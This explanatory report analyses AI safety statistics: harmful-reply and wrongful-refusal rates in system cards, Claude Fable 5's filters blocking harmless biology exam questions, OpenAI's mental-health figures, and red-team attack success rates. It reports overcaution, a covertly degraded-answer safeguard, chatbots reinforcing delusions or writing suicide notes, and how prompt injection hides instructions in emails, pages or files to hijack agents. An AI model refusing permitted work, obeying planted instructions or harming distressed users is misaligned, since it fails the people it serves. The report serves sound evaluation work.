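Anthropic's main figure is the share of harmful requests for which the reply didn't facilitate the harm, such as the 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave a harmful reply to 3.66% of such requests through the API, without a system prompt, and 1.46% on claude.ai. Anthropic credits the lower rate to the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. But the API figure combines replies written with and without "thinking", or reasoning before answering, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with thinking on, so some of the improvement may come from the thinking.

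In Anthropic's longer conversations, a second model plays a user whose persona, aims and tactics policy experts describe. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects because the grading rules differ. A model that scores 86% on child safety and 95% on another subject isn't necessarily worse at child safety.

xAI, the maker of Grok, has used one set of single requests for several models. The set contains several thousand prompts in six languages, and another model judges whether Grok helped or refused. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the share of harmful requests answered as 0.00. The share was 0.05 to 0.07 in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and 0.00 again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Since xAI rounds to two decimals, 0.00 means less than 0.5%. On 4,000 prompts, that could be as many as 19 harmful replies.

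Keeping the same prompts makes it easier to compare models if everything else stays the same. xAI tested Grok 4 with its refusal policy in the system prompt and found that the policy made the model refuse far more harmful requests. In the later cards, xAI describes the test as one of "the underlying model". If xAI left the policy out when it tested Grok 4.1, that alone could explain the higher rate.

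Grok 4.20 did much worse in harder tests. xAI used an automated tool to put the model in detailed scenarios that pressured it to misbehave, and it cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios. The rate was 32% in scenarios where it worked as an agent and the system prompt encouraged misuse. In the same audit, the chat rates were 19% for Grok 4 and 33% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 did worst of the three models in both tests, though each model's rate of misbehavior differed widely between the two tests.

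The company published its next cards under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests, down from 1.10% for Grok 4.5. These requests range from openly criminal to well disguised. SpaceXAI describes the tests as representative of consumer chat, but they include only requests that the model should refuse, so the 0.93% isn't a share of consumer traffic. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 3,000, harmful replies would have fallen from 33 to 28, which could easily be chance.

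The three companies also disagree about what is harmful. xAI's policy for Grok 4 covers requests that show a clear intention to do something that threatens severe harm to others, including fraud and hacking. OpenAI counts gratuitously gory writing as a failure even if nobody intends to hurt anyone. Anthropic marks down replies about illegal drugs that give more practical detail than harm reduction would justify. A gory short story could therefore fail OpenAI's test, but xAI would have no reason to include a request for one in its own.

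### Why a harm score needs a refusal score

A program that refused every request would get a perfect score on all of these tests. A harm score is therefore informative only alongside the rate of wrongful refusals, which is the share of harmless requests that a model or its filter declines. The table gives both rates where a system card reports them together. It uses biology scores for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI publishes them for both harmful and harmless prompts.

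| Model and test | Harmful requests mishandled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, severe biology requests | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, severe biology requests | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, API | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5, API | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Claude Fable 5, claude.ai | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, API | 5.33% | 0% |
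| Grok 4.20, single requests | Under 0.5% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6, single requests | 0.93% | Not reported |

Readers can compare Astra with Sol, and Opus 5 with Fable 5 in the same setting, because the developer ran the same test on both models in each pair. Fable 5.1's rates come from a later version of Anthropic's test, so its 5.33% shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 3.66%. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5.1, released alongside Fable 5.1, gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, while rarely refusing harmless ones. Rates from different companies can't be compared because the prompts, policies and graders all differ, so Grok's 0.93% doesn't show that Grok is safer than Claude Opus 5.

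The two kinds of error tend to trade off. On claude.ai, Opus 5 gave fewer harmful replies than through the API but refused five times as many harmless requests. A simple index shows whether a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or has just become more cautious:

index = share of harmful requests handled safely + share of harmless requests answered − 1

A model that refuses everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that answers everything or refuses at random also scores 0 if every answer to a harmful request is harmful. A perfect model scores 1. On OpenAI's biology test, Sol's index is 0.932 and Astra's is 0.976, so Astra, the new model, separates harmful requests from harmless ones better, even though it refuses more of the harmless ones.

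SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, found a similar pattern when it tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra therefore scores higher on the index, at 0.782 compared with 0.652, but it wrongly refuses harmless requests almost five times as often.

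The index gives both errors equal weight, although one may do more harm than the other and the two kinds of request may not be equally common. If one in 1,000 biology requests is severe and OpenAI's test rates apply to all of them, switching from Sol to Astra would prevent about 55 dangerous replies per million requests and add about 11,000 wrongful refusals. That may be worthwhile if one dangerous reply could help someone build a weapon. The actual number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, because test sets of harmless prompts tend to include many that look suspicious.

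OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, meaning that it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. This may be true of OpenAI's general tests, but OpenAI reports that wrongful refusals increased slightly on biology. It also cautions that the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may be partly due to refusing too much.

xAI gives no rate of wrongful refusals in the Grok 4.20 card. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI assembled both dangerous and harmless biology questions but published only the share of dangerous ones that the model refused, which was 100%. A filter that blocked every biology question would also have scored 100%.

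SpaceXAI reports both rates for HackerBench, its own test of cybersecurity requests, which it ran on its own and competitors' models. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of requests that were harmful or dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders) and refused no harmless ones. The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with 22.8% to 35.7% and refused at most 1.1% of harmless requests. All the models faced the same tasks, so these rates are easier to compare than figures from separate cards. But SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and other companies deliberately allow some dual-use work. For example, Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for security flaws because programmers need to find and fix them. Part of the gap therefore reflects how closely each company's policy matches SpaceXAI's.

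### Claude Fable 5: under 5% of sessions, nearly 100% of biology questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put filters in front of the model to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data showing that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all".

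Outside testers saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several organizations that test AI models. An individual test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used only harmless exam questions.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users | Under 5% |
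| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a broad test of ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| False-positive test | Harmless exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All of these figures can be true at once. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity, and the filters flag all of them and 1% of the rest. The filters would then trigger in about 3% of sessions, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. Vals AI's result would be nearly 100% because it covers only those two subjects. If those subjects did trigger the filters almost every time, they can't have made up more than 5% of sessions.

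A biologist can learn very little from Anthropic's average, because the filters may trigger in every session for someone who studies viruses and never for someone who uses Claude for legal writing. The filters would also appear to trigger less often if biologists gave up and took their questions to another company's model, because the average would no longer include their sessions.

Task length helps explain the 35%. An agent working on a long task reads files, runs commands and writes many intermediate messages, and any of these steps could trigger a filter. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a 43-step task has a 35% chance of at least one flag. Subject matter also contributed, since the testers found that the filters flagged science questions.

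The testers' other figures suggest a fallback rate lower than 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% combined. If these are ordinary averages over the same tasks, Opus 4.8 must have taken over in about 15% of them. With a fallback rate of 35%, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%. The 35% may therefore include tasks that the testers left out of the combined pass rate.

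The way testers score refusals can matter more than the number of refusals. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused. Together, the models got 93.18% right and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Fable 5's filters must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

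### The test with harmless exam questions

Neither Anthropic's session figure nor Vals AI's refusal rate measures wrongful refusals, because both can include requests that the filters correctly stopped. The false-positive test avoids this problem. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions. They stopped all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filters let through every question in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same software, so the cause was almost certainly the filters and not the wording of the prompts.

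The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, where the filters blocked 72%, and half from subjects where they blocked none. A test with more philosophy questions would have given a lower rate. High-school biology triggered the filters more often than virology, but with only 15 questions each, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The evidence that the filters block most high-school biology questions is stronger, because they blocked all 15, which implies a true rate of at least 78% if those questions are typical of the subject.

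Both sets of prompts could be called "cybersecurity questions", but the refusal rate was zero on the computer security exam questions and nearly 100% in Vals AI's test. The exam questions ask for textbook knowledge, while the filters may have reacted mainly to practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. It measured these rates, and the rates of harmful replies in the same system card, without the filters it uses in production. The public could use the model only with those filters, which blocked many harmless questions. People who used Fable 5 at launch therefore probably got fewer harmful replies and far more refusals than these rates indicate.

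### A safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's safeguards initially worked in secret. Anthropic planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company dropped the secrecy a day after the announcement, following an outcry from researchers, and instead openly switched such users to Opus 4.8.

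This safeguard triggered in 0.03% of queries and for 0.1% of organizations. These figures are consistent with the 5%, which covers all the filters and counts sessions. If each session had 20 queries and triggers were independent, a rate of 0.03% per query would mean that the safeguard triggered in about 0.6% of sessions.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the LessWrong post that reports the two rates, accepts that they are low but argues that they understate the damage, because a much larger share of users may worry that Anthropic has secretly weakened their answers and so distrust every odd result. Many people on Twitter insisted that the true rate must be higher, but they could not check while the safeguard was invisible, because a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake. Once the switch was visible, users could at least count how often it happened to them.

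### Why nobody can repeat the launch tests

The filters run on Anthropic's servers, and the company can adjust them at any time without changing the model or its name. The day after the announcement, the writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the filters switched the conversation to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong review, reports that false alarms had become less of a problem by the September release. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 for a time after the launch, so outsiders couldn't test it during that period.

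If someone ran the same 120 exam questions today and the filters blocked only two, the original count might have been wrong, or Anthropic might have fixed the filters. There would be no way to tell from the new test, because the old filters are no longer available to the public. The exam test's questions, code and individual results are public, so others can check the arithmetic and reuse the method, but they can't reproduce the conditions. Even the accounts from June differ on how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handled flagged requests. The exam test got error messages, while The Batch reports that Claude Code passed the requests to Opus 4.8.

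Anthropic can make the comparison that outsiders can't. For the Opus 5 card, it took cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then compared how often the Fable 5 and Opus 5 filters blocked that work, and found the newer filters blocked significantly less. If Anthropic kept a copy of the June filters, it could run the 120 exam questions through them in the same way.

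The "more than 95%" figure has the same weakness as the outside tests. Anthropic based it on what it called early data, so it describes the model's filters and users at that time. A session rate from December could be much lower whether or not the original figure was correct.

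## Users in distress: OpenAI's mental-health percentages

AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The percentages describe what users write, unlike the safety scores in system cards, which rate a model's replies.

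The table uses the wording of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had recently reached 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
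|---|---|---|---|
| "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A message that only hints at suicide could therefore count toward the 0.05% of messages without its sender being counted among the 1.2 million users.

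Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the three groups together and got nearly three million people. But OpenAI had said in a footnote that some users belong to more than one group. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, with maximum overlap, to 2.96 million, with none.

These figures don't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis.

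### How many replies were bad

News reports often confused how common these conversations are with how well ChatGPT handles them. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, wrote that OpenAI had raised GPT-5's "crisis response accuracy to 91%". The 91% comes from a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, so it isn't a rate for ordinary traffic. A reader therefore can't take 9% of 1.2 million and conclude that 108,000 suicidal people a week get a bad reply.

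Other reports misstated what the numbers meant or where they came from. MyJoyOnline included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania. Fortune (2025) attributed what appear to be OpenAI's own estimates to an audit by the medical journal BMJ, making them seem independently checked.

For real traffic, OpenAI published only how much the share of bad replies had fallen since the version of GPT-5 from August 15. It estimated a reduction of 65% in difficult mental-health conversations, 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Calculating the number of bad replies requires the share itself:

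bad replies = messages showing signs of distress × share of replies that are bad

The next table applies a 65% reduction to three invented starting shares, for 1 million messages that show signs of distress.

| Share of bad replies before | Share after | Bad replies before | Bad replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 500,000 | 175,000 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 100,000 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 10,000 | 3,500 |

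OpenAI's announcement is compatible with every row. To calculate the reduction, OpenAI must have estimated the share of bad replies before and after the update. It may have less confidence in those shares than in the reduction, because missing the same proportion of both models' bad replies would make the shares too low without changing the reduction.

The severity of the remaining failures is also unclear. OpenAI counts replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior", which could include a reply that omits a helpline and one that encourages suicide. If the update mostly fixed the milder failures, serious harm may have fallen by much less than 65%.

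OpenAI did publish starting levels for its hard tests. The table shows how often the August and October versions of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules, and compares the resulting drop in failures with OpenAI's other two estimates.

| Subject | Compliance on hard tests | Drop in failures on hard tests | Drop in real traffic | Drop found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
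| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

Two of the three drops are larger on the hard tests than in real traffic, perhaps because the choice of prompts again favors the newer model.

The clinicians found the smallest improvement. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced in August. If GPT-4o was the worst of the three models, the improvement over it should have been the largest. Perhaps GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5 did. The clinicians may also have seen different conversations, or graded more strictly than OpenAI's automated grader.

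### What clinicians agreed on

OpenAI graded replies against "taxonomies", its term for detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. Outside mental-health experts reviewed its definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the wider project. Some wrote model answers, some rated replies, and others gave general advice, so the total is not a count of clinicians who approved each definition.

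When clinicians graded the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that every reply has a correct grade, that each clinician gives it with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Two clinicians then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If clinicians agree on 71% to 77% of replies, the share that each judges correctly, a, is about 82% to 87%. If they are equally likely to err in either direction, each would approve only 82% to 87% of the replies from a perfect model. Such a model could score 91% only by chance.

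An automated grader produced OpenAI's 91% by applying OpenAI's rules, and a program can apply a rule consistently even where clinicians disagree about whether the rule is right. The figure must therefore measure something other than a typical clinician's approval. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the grader agreed with the clinicians. Anthropic advises researchers who build such tests to check graders against human experts and report the agreement.

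The disagreement may also explain part of the gap between the clinicians' results and the automated ones. Suppose the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, and clinicians misjudged 15% of the good replies and 15% of the bad ones. They would report a drop from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. The clinicians' reported reductions of 39% to 52% could therefore understate the improvement.

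Even the agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies the clinicians approved. If each approved 80% of replies at random, two of them would agree 68% of the time, close to the 71% OpenAI observed. If each approved half at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 71% would be much more impressive.

### Why OpenAI calls its estimates uncertain

OpenAI cautions that its estimates of how common these conversations are may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change. It also notes that false alarms are a problem when measuring something rare, and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

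A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users would flag about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, more than the 560,000 that OpenAI estimated show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's detector must have made fewer false alarms than that, or the company must have corrected for them, but OpenAI gives neither the detector's error rates nor any details of a correction. False alarms and missed cases can also cancel out. If half of 560,000 flagged users were false alarms and the detector missed half of the real cases, the total would still be right.

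The definition of mental-health use can change the reported rate even more than the detector can. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarizes a study in which McBain and colleagues used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. The share related to mental health was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which a real person sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when they counted any mental-health content.

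Those percentages are also uncertain because the classifier makes errors. On 370 conversations that people had labeled, it identified 87% of the relevant ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. At that error rate, false positives alone would amount to about 5% of all conversations, slightly more than the study's higher figure. The classifier probably made fewer errors on ordinary conversations, but the 370-conversation test is too small to show how many fewer.

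### Requests for more data

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticized the company in a New York Times essay for omitting earlier figures that would show whether the situation had improved. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he asked for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, like the safety reports that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish.

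Adler's objection applies even if the 65% reduction is correct, because that figure measures ChatGPT's replies, not how many users are in crisis. If the share of messages showing signs of distress had doubled over the same period, a 65% drop in the failure rate would have reduced the number of bad replies by only 30%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a public test made with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, reports more than a billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

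Mental-health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. This is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07%, since most people prone to delusions won't show signs of psychosis to a chatbot in a given week. But the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies, and OpenAI didn't publish how common the milder signs in its taxonomy were, such as isolated delusions.

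OpenAI had warned in October that its tools would keep changing and that later measurements might not be comparable. It could reduce this problem by running one version of its detector on conversations from several different months. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, says high-risk conversations are rare but gives no new estimate.

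The May post instead describes changes that help ChatGPT notice danger building up over time, including short notes about earlier conversations. In difficult tests with long conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. OpenAI again left out the starting levels, but we can learn more from these figures than from the 65% reduction because a model can't respond safely more than 100% of the time. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier score for suicide and self-harm was at most 67%, so at least a third of those responses were not the intended safe ones. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%, so at least half were not.

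### Tests with simulated users

OpenAI also tests its models in long conversations with simulated users, which are programs designed to draw out bad replies. In May 2026, 99.9% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages complied with policy in conversations about mental health, 96.3% in those about emotional reliance, and 91.3% in those about self-harm. OpenAI considered the model largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, which had scored 92.4% on self-harm. But GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 97.6%, so the share of self-harm messages that broke policy more than tripled over two releases, from 2.4% to 8.7%. OpenAI said it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant with real users.

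The 91.3% comes from a different test than the nearly identical 91% from October 2025, and it counts every message the model sends. If every conversation had ten replies, each with an independent 8.7% chance of being bad, about 60% of conversations would contain at least one bad reply.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much larger test in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

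Transluce gives both levels, so readers can see that the improvement was large and that some new models still fail often. The percentages don't apply to real users, since Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases. It also had to test the older models through the API, without the safeguards people had when using them in an app. For newer models, Transluce found that consumer chatbots were generally no safer than the API versions, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

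A single pass-or-fail score can hide the fact that a reply both helps and harms. Axios reports that models increasingly combine the two, for example by urging a user to seek support while also writing the farewell note the user requested. That reply would pass a test that checks only for a helpline but fail one that checks only for harmful assistance. OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's report showed encouraging progress and that more work was underway. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

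To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had extracted from real chats. It published its transcripts and grading rules, so others can regrade the replies, but they can't compare the simulated users with the original conversations. Moore, a researcher who had studied how chatbots respond to people in distress, told Tech Policy Press that he wanted to see how these problems appeared in "actual people's interactions with chatbots". Real chat logs could show how a conversation turns to mental health and whether the person or the chatbot drives a delusion.

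## Successful attacks: the rates in red-team reports

In July 2026 Anthropic published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 ranging from 0.08% to 95%. The lowest rate is the share of attempts that worked against the model in a web browser with the company's strongest safeguards on. The highest is the share of 40 coding scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked with the safeguards off.

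Attack success rates come from red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The rate is the share of attempts, or of the attackers' goals, that a judge counts as successful. Unlike the simulated users in mental-health tests, who put pressure on a model through conversation, red-teamers try anything that might work. Some use jailbreaks, and others use prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. They hide instructions in an email, web page or file and hope that an AI agent will obey them while working for someone else.

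### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare the attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a drug than survive three years without it, that doesn't show the drug is better, however many patients took part. They argue that red-team studies often make this kind of comparison.

In their framework, the rate is an estimate of a probability that depends on three choices: the definition of success, the distribution of goals (which harmful things attackers want, and how often), and the conditions, such as what the attackers know and how many attempts they get. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately.

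One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. They collected one reply per request for the established method. For their own, they collected 392 replies per request under varied settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single reply is harmful, while the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is. The new method may be better, but that can't be determined by comparing these two rates.

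To see how much the repetition contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. Under nearly all settings, about 20% of replies were harmful. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries was higher, and it grew as the settings made replies more random. More randomness hardly changed the average chance of success but spread it over more requests. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, which was often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

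They also took the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaking methods and sent each one, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best method on this model, with about 50 variants per prompt, and less than 60% for most of the others. Repeating the unchanged prompts did nearly as well as the best method, although the two teams used different judges and some of the prompts are barely harmful.

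Researchers also combine the results of several attacks in different ways. Suppose ten attacks each work on a different one of ten goals. The success rate is 100% if a goal counts as reached when any attack works, but 10% if the researchers report the best single attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the term "Top-1" for both.

The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking of models. Andriushchenko and colleagues graded their jailbreak with a rule-based program and an AI judge. It succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the program, but on 64% and 36% according to the AI judge. A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add nonsense text that may lead to muddled replies, which certain judges misclassify as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a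 judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

### What a hundred attempts do to a 2% chance

If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the formula for runs of replies gives a chance of about 87% that at least one of 100 succeeds. But a published rate of 2% is usually an average over many goals, and those goals may not be equally hard. The share of goals that attackers reach within k attempts is

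average over all goals of 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance per attempt for one goal. The table applies this formula to four invented sets of goals, all with an average of 2% per attempt.

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the goals have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| A tenth of the goals have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
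| One goal in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Repeated attempts raise the success rate only for goals that an attacker reaches on some attempts but not others. For a given average success rate per attempt, the rate after many attempts is highest when all goals are equally hard, so 87% is an upper limit for independent attempts. The true rate could be anywhere between 2% and 87%, and finding it requires repeating the attempts on each goal.

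### Three sets of published rates

The next table shows what is public about the tests behind some well-known attack rates. The rates come from Anthropic's July card, xAI's Grok 4 card, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of a US government comparison from September 2025. NIST is the US standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models.

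| Test | Goals | Attempts | Judge | Safeguards | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fixed attacks | 28 scenarios, such as stealing or destroying data | Up to 15 | Not stated | Off for Claude, unknown for rivals | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, coding agents | 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Not stated | Off, then on | Anthropic, with an outside company's tool |
| xAI, AgentDojo | Malicious tasks hidden in an agent's data | Not stated | Not stated | Safety instructions on | xAI |
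| xAI, AgentHarm | Malicious tasks requested openly | Not stated | Not stated | Safety instructions on | xAI |
| NIST, hijacking | Phishing, running malware, stealing logins | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | US government |
| NIST, jailbreaking | Overtly malicious requests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | US government |

### Anthropic's prompt-injection tests

Anthropic's 1,130 fixed attacks come from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each attack had worked on several models. The last column below shows what the 15-attempt rate would be if every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent.

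| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts with equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The attack success rate for Sol is about 15 times that for Opus 5 with one attempt, and ten times with 15 attempts. Anthropic cites the ratio for 15 attempts, and also points out that a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Sol may have had extra safeguards during the test, while Opus 5 had none, so the difference in safeguards can't explain Opus 5's lower rate.

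In other tests, Anthropic did not fix the attacks in advance. It used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice for coding and computer use, and attacks by professional red-teamers for browsers. The next table gives the results for Opus 5 with reasoning on and safeguards off.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with equal odds |
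|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | About 40 |

The first two rates per attempt are nearly the same, but attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts came from that one scenario, so an engineer who saw only the 0.54% rate might wrongly look for a general weakness.

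Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who plants instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents read cares about the rate per attempt, since 0.56% would mean 56 hijacked agents on average. An attacker who can keep trying to break into one company cares about the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know their target's exact setup, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Its 200-attempt results therefore probably overstate the risk to most targets.

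Safeguards lowered most of these rates. Programs that check incoming text for hidden instructions reduced the share of coding attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. With the strongest safeguards, no browser attack succeeded. Anthropic made 10 attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, so by the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could be breakable within 10 attempts. For Claude Mythos 5, the coding safeguards barely changed the share of successful attempts (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rise is probably due to chance, because a few lucky attempts can add several scenarios to the count.

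### Low rates on a standard test

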